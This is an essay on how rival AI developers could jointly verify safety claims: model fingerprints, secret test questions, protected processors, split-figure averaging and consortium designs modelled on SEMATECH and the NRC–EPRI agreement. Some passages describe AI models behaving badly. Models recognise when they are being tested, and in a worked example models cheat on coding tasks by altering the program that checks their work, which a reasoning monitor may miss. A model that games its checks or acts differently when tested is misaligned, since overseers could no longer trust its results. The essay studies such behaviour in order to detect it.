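Companies often have several versions of a model, and the safest one may not be the one customers use. To help check whether customers are getting the version that was tested, an evaluator can record the model's cryptographic fingerprint during testing and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code.

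A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that customers get the same protection, because many safeguards are separate programs that filter questions and answers. Evaluators also need a record of the filters' settings. After the release, they can send a few test questions from ordinary customer accounts to see whether the filters respond as agreed. They would have to repeat the check from time to time, since a company can change a filter in minutes.

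If an evaluator sends hidden test questions to the company's servers, the company may be able to record them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz noted that Gemini 4 Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that it was unclear how much that recognition affected its results.

When a second laboratory repeats a test, its results will rarely match the first laboratory's exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If two laboratories each run 400 attacks, and 30 per cent succeed in one and 36 per cent in the other, chance could explain the difference. The laboratories should therefore agree in advance how large a gap would require an investigation.

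### Calculations on data that nobody else can see

Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A developer could load its encrypted model into this area, and a tester could load its secret questions. A program that both sides had agreed on would run the test and release only the score. The processor would also produce a signed record of which program it had run, so both sides could check that it was the one they had agreed on.

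Cloud companies already sell this kind of protection for other confidential data. But partners would have to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into these protected areas. The tester would also see only the score, and so couldn't investigate a strange answer.

Companies can calculate an average without special hardware. Suppose an attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time against one company's model, 35 per cent against a second and 41 per cent against a third. Each company splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to the original, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others:

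| | Company A receives or keeps | Company B receives or keeps | Company C receives or keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 20 | 50 | −70 | 40 |
| B's figure, 35 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| C's figure, 41 | −30 | 60 | 11 |
| Total that each announces | 32 | −7 | 71 |

The three totals add up to 96, so the average is 32 per cent, and no company has seen another's figure. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to pool pay data for a study of the gender wage gap. Two of the companies could still work out the third's figure if they shared their own with each other. The calculation would also hide a false figure, so partners would still need an auditor.

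### An example with two companies

Suppose Company A has written a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and flags shortcuts. It shares the monitor with Company B, and both want to know whether it works on their unreleased models. They hire an independent laboratory, which proceeds as follows:

1. The laboratory and the companies agree on the number of tasks, the definition of a shortcut and what they will publish.
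2. Each company gives the laboratory a fingerprint of its model and a list of its safeguards.
3. The laboratory gives each model 400 secret programming tasks that it can complete honestly or by cheating, for example by altering the program that checks its work.
4. It inspects the finished work to see when the model cheated, and then checks whether the monitor flagged those cases.
5. After each model's release, it checks that the fingerprint and safeguards still match.

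The fourth step matters because of Google's experience. If the lab counted only the shortcuts that a model mentioned, the monitor could look excellent even if it missed the unmentioned ones.

| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | The monitor, its own results and the joint finding | The secret tasks, B's model and B's detailed results |
| Company B | The monitor, its own results and the joint finding | The secret tasks, A's model and A's detailed results |
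| Laboratory | The monitor, the tasks, and both models' reasoning and finished work | The model files and training data |
| Public | A description of the method, the joint finding and a list of what the parties withheld | The tasks, the reasoning and each company's results |

To keep the tasks secret from the companies, the laboratory would need either a protected processor or a firm promise from the companies not to record its questions. If it used the processor, the agreed program would have to release the reasoning and finished work to the laboratory as well as the score.

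Suppose A's model cheats on 80 tasks and the monitor catches 64 of them, or 80 per cent. B's model cheats on 50 and the monitor catches 20, or 40 per cent. If the laboratory announced that the monitor caught 84 of 130 cases of cheating across both models, about 65 per cent, B could subtract its own figures and learn that the monitor caught 64 of 80 for A's model.

The laboratory could announce only whether the monitor had caught at least half the shortcuts on both models. If the answer is no, and A knows the monitor met that threshold on its own model, A learns that the monitor fell short on B's, but not by how much. Two companies can't avoid this small leak entirely, but they can accept it before the test begins or wait for a third company to join.

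Both would benefit from this result, which neither could have obtained alone. A would learn that its monitor depends on something about its own model, and B would learn not to rely on that monitor.

METR came closest to this arrangement in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, not testing a method the companies had shared. But the pilot showed that four rivals would give the same outsider access to their internal models. METR also reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

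### Which checks are available now

| Technique | State of use in AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visits by outside evaluators | In use, including METR's work at Anthropic |
| Permanently embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic |
| Hidden test questions | In use |
| Tests by a second laboratory | Occasional, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 |
| Outside audits of company controls | Beginning, under the White House accord |
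| Model fingerprints | Standard for other software, but not a routine public check on frontier models |
| Protected processors | In commercial use for other data, but still at the prototype stage for testing AI models |
| Calculations on split figures | In use for simple statistics elsewhere, with no known programme among frontier developers |
| Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer | Prototypes, mostly for small models because the calculations are slow |

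In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Experts told Nolan that the developers wanted a neutral way to verify that everyone was following the same rules.

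The same tools would be useful even if nobody slowed down, because companies could use them to check one another's safety claims. They are also a good subject for joint research, because a better way to verify a rival's test results is unlikely to win a company many customers, so it loses little by sharing one. A sensible early project would be to test one developer's frontier model on a protected processor, using secret questions from a government institute, and then let another laboratory try to break the protection.

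## Who should pay and who should decide

A laboratory that tests rivals' unreleased models needs a budget, and someone has to choose its tests and settle disputes over what it publishes. The table compares how earlier programmes handled funding and control. It also includes SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, and an agreement between the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for electricity companies, because both bear directly on these questions.

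| Programme and members | Public share of the money | Regulator's role | What members share | Who holds the data | Who chooses the research | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEI: vehicle and engine makers | Half of core funding by design, less since 2025 | EPA pays and advises on priorities | Money | HEI and the scientists it pays | An independent committee, within a plan the sponsors help to shape | A sponsor stops paying |
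| PSTC: drug companies | Part of the host institute's budget | FDA and others advise, then judge the tests | Toxicity tests and supporting studies | The companies | The companies, with regulators' advice | Companies leave or grants stop |
| ASIAS: airlines | FAA pays | FAA sits on the board but limits inspectors' access | Flight data and staff reports | MITRE | A board of officials, companies and unions | Airlines withhold data or FAA stops paying |
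| PARTS: carmakers | All | NHTSA has one vote | Vehicle equipment records | MITRE | A board that must agree unanimously | Carmakers leave or federal money stops |
| Smog agreement of 1955: US carmakers | None known | Some contact, no control | Patents and technical data | Each company | A trade association committee | The Justice Department sued |
| SEMATECH: US chipmakers | About half for its first decade | None | Money, staff and research results | The consortium | Members, with large firms reputedly strongest | Members leave on two years' notice |
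| NRC–EPRI agreement: nuclear utilities, through EPRI | Varies by project | NRC is an equal partner | Experiments, data and costs | Both parties | Managers from both sides, by agreement | Either side leaves a project on 30 days' notice |
| NIST AI Consortium: more than 280 organisations | NIST pays for its own part | None | Mainly expertise and test methods | Members and NIST | NIST | An administration loses interest |
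| UK Alignment Project: AI developers and other funders | Not disclosed | None | Money and computing credits | The researchers | AISI, though funders may apply their own criteria | No new round of grants |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab: AI developers | £100 million, beside up to £200 million in company support | MHRA works with the lab but has no announced say over research | Models, credits and staff | Not announced | The lab, with scientific advisers | Not announced |
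| Frontier Model Forum: six AI companies | None | None | Warnings about flaws and attacks | The members | The members | Members stop sharing |

Airlines and carmakers hand over sensitive records, and the government pays for the analysis. HEI's sponsors pay much of the cost of its work but reveal nothing about their engines. Three programmes are too few to establish a rule, but a company that shares valuable data will probably resist paying a large fee too, so an AI consortium that demands both may fail to get either.

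### SEMATECH: half the money from Washington

In the early 1980s Japanese chipmakers rapidly gained market share, and the US Defense Department worried about depending on foreign chips. In August 1987 fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH to improve their chip manufacturing. The consortium could not sell chips, and its members remained free to do any other research on their own.

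The Defense Department matched the companies' contributions up to $100 million a year, which gave SEMATECH an annual budget of about $200 million. Each company paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). Members also lent engineers, who made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff and spent 6 to 30 months at the consortium's site in Austin, Texas. Several executives said this personal contact was the easiest way to pass on what SEMATECH had learned.

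SEMATECH began by buying manufacturing equipment and experimenting with it on its own production lines. Around 1990 it started paying equipment makers to develop better machines instead. Spending on such projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of the budget. The stated aim was to strengthen American suppliers, but the change also suited members that competed with one another. A chipmaker's production methods are among its most valuable secrets, and a member that shared them could lose its advantage. All the members could buy the improved machines without revealing how they ran their factories.

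AI developers also share suppliers, including chip designers, cloud companies and contractors that build test environments. A consortium could pay these suppliers to make processors that verify which model is running, or test environments that a model can't escape. Every developer would benefit without having to show its training methods to a rival.

The chipmakers LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris, another chipmaker, followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned its original goal of developing manufacturing processes and was handing cash to equipment companies.

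Smaller firms had a different complaint. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small companies said they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers for a year. A company with chip sales of $20 million would have paid the $1 million minimum, or 5 per cent of its sales, while one with sales of $3 billion would have paid $15 million, or 0.5 per cent. Firms that stayed out also had to wait longer for new machines. At first, suppliers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to outsiders for a year. SEMATECH suspended that rule in late 1991 after fierce criticism, but members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

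In mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on Defense Department money by the 1997 financial year. According to reports that Irwin and Klenow cite, the government and the consortium had understood from the start that the subsidy would end after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. The companies therefore had years to prepare, and they were already paying half the cost.

### Less duplication or less effort?

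Irwin and Klenow examined whether SEMATECH changed its members' total research spending. They used the accounts of 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993 to compare research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members. The figures included members' payments to SEMATECH. They adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age and conditions across the industry.

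Members spent between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points less of their sales on research than the comparison predicted. The members in the data had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a fall of 1.4 points, near the middle of that range, comes to:

1.4% × $20.7 billion ≈ $290 million

Irwin and Klenow rounded this to $300 million a year, a large reduction for companies that spent about $2.2 billion on research that year.

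Irwin and Klenow think SEMATECH's members had stopped paying separately for the same work. If five chipmakers would each have tested a new machine, SEMATECH could test it once and give all five the results. But the companies may also have cut research that nobody else was doing, perhaps because they expected the consortium to solve their problems. Spending figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Irwin and Klenow acknowledged that they had not explicitly tested their explanation, and their estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to settle the question.

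The data also cover only six of the fourteen founders, and companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the calculation missed. A chapter from the US National Research Council, *SEMATECH Revisited*, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. "Marginally" seems harsh, because seven of the paper's eight estimates are more than two standard errors below zero, which would rarely happen by chance. The small number of members is a better reason for caution.

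For AI safety, the difference between these explanations matters more than the size of the saving. Three developers that stop building the same test separately can spend the savings on studying other dangers, but the public may be worse off if each cuts its own safety team because the consortium has one. Some duplication is useful, since a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes. A government could require members to maintain their own safety spending as a condition of its grant, but it would need an auditor to stop companies from relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

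Irwin and Klenow point out that companies should be willing to pay for joint research that saves them money, so avoiding duplication does not justify a subsidy. Public money makes more sense when much of the benefit goes to people outside the consortium. It is therefore easier to justify for research on whether a model can deceive its testers than for a shared tool that mainly reduces developers' costs.

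### Natcast and the risk of relying on one government

The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act required the Commerce Department to establish a national semiconductor research centre as a consortium of government and industry. The Biden administration arranged for a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it. On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, the administration signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast worth up to $7.4 billion. The agreement provided nearly all of Natcast's funding and limited the government's right to cancel.

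In August 2025, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Lutnick (2025), told Natcast that the agreement was void. A federal agency cannot create a corporation to do its work unless a law specifically allows it, and Lutnick argued that the 2022 Act did not. He also accused Biden officials of handpicking the committee that chose Natcast's board and filling the organisation with former colleagues. The Department of Justice (2025) agreed that Natcast's creation was illegal, and said that an agency could not avoid the law by asking private individuals to set up the corporation. According to Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, the department had informally advised the previous administration that the plan was lawful.

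Natcast laid off most of its staff, and three planned research facilities lost their federal money. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had spent years working with Natcast and that many would now stay out of whatever replaced it. In August 2026 Congress's auditors found that the Commerce Department had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion provided for chip research. The department had no plan or timeline for fully meeting its legal duty to establish the centre, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Commerce Department to Detail Plans for Semiconductor R&D Programs*.

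An American agency that wanted to create an AI consortium would therefore be wise to get explicit authority from Congress, or the companies could found one themselves and invite the government to contribute. Neither approach guarantees government funding, as the cut in HEI's grant showed, but a consortium that gets half its income from members can survive a cut that would close one funded almost entirely by the state.

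The balance between public and private funding can also change over time. Imec, a chip research centre in Belgium, began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 received 75 per cent of its budget from industry. Such a shift would be more awkward for a safety laboratory, because it would have to criticise the companies that provided most of its income.

### Shared experiments, separate conclusions

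The NRC regulates America's nuclear power plants, while EPRI works for the utilities that run them. Both need to know how reactor parts age and what happens in an accident, and the experiments are expensive. In *Plan for Increased Cooperative Research with Industry and Other Federal Agencies*, Callan (1997) told the NRC's commissioners that the agency was spending about $7 million a year on joint programmes whose total cost exceeded $50 million. The NRC's research budget was shrinking, so he proposed a wider agreement with EPRI. The two organisations signed the first version that year.

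The 2021 version of the NRC and EPRI's *Memorandum of Understanding* allows them to design an experiment together, share its cost and check that the data are sound. They "shall not jointly interpret the results", so each decides separately what the data mean, and only the NRC decides whether to change a regulation. EPRI needs written permission to say that the NRC endorses a study, and nothing NRC staff agree to in a project binds the agency when it considers a licence.

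Suppose a joint experiment finds that a type of electrical cable still works after 50 years of simulated ageing. EPRI might advise utilities to use such cables for longer. The NRC could accept the same measurements but decide that the test had not reproduced the heat of a serious accident, and leave its limit unchanged.

The agreement also helps the NRC check the industry's work. EPRI lets nine named NRC employees use its reactor accident simulation software to compare the results with those of the NRC's program and to examine what utilities submit. An AI regulator could similarly run a developer's safety tests alongside its own.

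Outsiders see little of the cooperation while it is under way, because the partners normally keep data private until the final report and meetings that discuss confidential information are usually closed. The partners may therefore influence each other's thinking long before they draw their separate conclusions. Most of the programmes under the 2021 agreement were due to end on 30 September 2026 unless the partners extended them.

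### A joint method for fire risk

A regulator has more difficulty staying independent when it helps write a method, because a method contains judgements as well as data. The NRC and EPRI faced this problem when they developed a way to estimate the risk from fires in nuclear plants.

EPRI wrote two methods for assessing fire risk, and in the 1990s almost every American nuclear utility used at least one of them to look for weaknesses. The NRC accepted them for that purpose but found technical problems that made them unsuitable for wider regulatory use. In 2005 the two organisations published a joint replacement, *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities*.

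An analyst using the method estimates how often a fire might start in each part of a plant, whether it would damage important cables before anyone put it out, and whether the operators could still shut the reactor down safely. In a simplified example with invented figures, a damaging fire might start in a room once in 1,000 years, have a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the cables, and then leave a 1 in 50 chance that the operators fail to prevent damage to the reactor core:

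0.001 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.000002 a year, or once in 500,000 years

Small changes in judgement could make a plant look much safer. If the team assumed that firefighters arrived too late 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the estimated risk would fall by 90%. A utility might then argue that it didn't need an expensive repair.

The NRC and EPRI used several safeguards against regulatory capture. Each appointed its own team, with a manager and specialists in fire, plant systems, electrical circuits and human error. Specialists from both sides drafted each part of the method together, and both teams reviewed it. Disputes went to the teams' managers and then to the project managers. If the two organisations still could not agree, either could publish a differing view. The report also stated that the NRC's participation did not imply approval of any plant's use of the method.

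Neither side used its right to dissent. This may mean that the discussions worked well, but specialists who spend years together can also become reluctant to disagree in public. The project's peer reviewers all came from the industry, most of them from utilities, so they were not a strong check on capture. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the project more independently in *Draft Final NUREG/CR-6850, "EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities"* (2005). The committee recommended publication but criticised the project because neither of the two plants testing the method had finished a full fire assessment. It also wanted more work on the uncertainties.

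### Fees for an AI consortium

Suppose an AI safety programme needs $50 million a year from three developers, and Company C lets anyone download its models for free:

| Company | AI revenue | Share of the three companies' computing power | Fee based on revenue | Fee based on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 50% | $39.8 million | $25 million |
| B | $10 billion | 30% | $10 million | $15 million |
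| C | $0.2 billion | 20% | $0.2 million | $10 million |

Computing power is a better guide than revenue to how capable a company's models might be and how much testing they need. But under the second formula, C would pay 5 per cent of its revenue and A less than 0.1 per cent. Developers also keep their computing plans secret. Revenue is easier to audit, although a company such as Google would have to separate its AI sales from the rest of its business. It would probably be fairest to set fees by revenue and use computing power only to decide which companies to invite. C would then pay little, and public money could cover the cost of testing its models.

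The programme should collect enough cash to pay its own scientists, because model credits can't pay salaries. Computer hardware is a more useful in-kind contribution than credits. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium to develop ways to check how companies and countries use their AI chips. The American government's testing centre and industry would lead it together. They estimate that a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, and suggest that AI and cloud companies supply the machines. A laboratory that controlled such a cluster could test any developer's model on it.

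A government could commit at the outset to pay half the cost for five years, on condition that most of the leading developers join. If it also announced when its support would shrink, members could plan for the change, as SEMATECH's members did.

### Votes, small developers and publication

If every member had a veto, as at PARTS, one company could stop an embarrassing study. Votes in proportion to fees would let Company A control the programme. A board of nine could have three seats for large developers, two for small and open-model developers, two for public bodies and two for independent scientists. If decisions needed six votes, the large developers could not pass or block one by themselves.

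The board would approve the budget and broad priorities. One committee of scientists would choose the studies and another would review the results, as at HEI. No vote should be able to force a company to hand over a model or trade secret, because companies would refuse to join on those terms. The consortium could still report that a company had declined to take part in a study.

Open-model developers need seats because some safeguards don't work for them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter after discovering a flaw, but an open-model developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Open-model developers may want research on safeguards that are hard to remove from the model itself, while their larger competitors would prefer to improve their filters.

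SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies and turned down the US subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi. A similar rule in AI would exclude Chinese developers, including those that release open models. Governments may insist on such a rule for work with unreleased models, but serious warnings should still reach outsiders, since a flaw in a widely used Chinese model can harm people anywhere. Members also should not get safety findings months before outsiders, the way SEMATECH's members got machines.

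The NRC and EPRI must both approve early publication of their joint data, but either can distribute the final report freely. An AI consortium could give members 60 days to ask for the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, then let an independent committee rule on the requests. The consortium should state in the published version what kind of material was removed. A member that disagreed with the findings could publish a reply but could not block the report's publication.

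The rules for leaving should treat money and information differently. SEMATECH protected its budget by requiring members to give two years' notice, whereas the NRC and EPRI can leave a project with 30 days' notice. A departing AI developer could stop supplying new information immediately but owe its fee for another year. The consortium would keep the data it already had until it finished the studies that used them, because otherwise a company could leave to suppress a bad result. The departing company would keep earlier findings and still receive urgent warnings, but would lose its vote and its private comparisons with other members.

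### Should the regulator be a partner?

The history of the fire methods is a strong argument for making the regulator a partner. The industry first wrote them largely on its own, the NRC later found them inadequate for wider use, and the two sides had to redo much of the work. If an AI regulator stays out of the research, companies could spend years developing a test that doesn't measure what the law requires. As a partner, the regulator could ask for a missing experiment while the laboratory still had the models and staff to run it.

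Public officials may also be able to bring rivals together when the companies can't do so themselves. Fist and colleagues argue that government leadership may be necessary for deep cooperation among the leading developers. It would also help the consortium focus on the checks that an international agreement would need. They have in mind the government's testing centre, which cannot enforce rules. A regulator could also require information from a company that refused to cooperate.

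The case for keeping the regulator out of joint research is strongest when it lacks its own experts. The NRC could appoint a full team to work opposite EPRI's, and its research office had funding for 197 full-time staff in 2021, according to Exchange Monitor's *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement*. A new AI regulator with a dozen specialists would have to rely on the companies' experts to explain the models, design the tests and interpret the results. It might then approve a weak test because nobody on its staff could see the problem. After an accident, it would find it awkward to admit that a test it had helped create was flawed. Companies may also be less candid in front of an official who can fine them.

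A regulator with enough experts should join on the NRC's terms, sharing experiments and data but deciding alone what they mean for the rules. Staff who help design a test should not later decide whether a company has passed it. Until the regulator has enough experts, a government AI institute could take the public seats on the board. The regulator could still propose questions and receive the full data, but the law would guarantee companies that it would not use their voluntary disclosures as the sole basis for a fine. The regulator would keep its ordinary investigative powers, so a company could not escape punishment for a dangerous product by reporting the danger to the consortium first.
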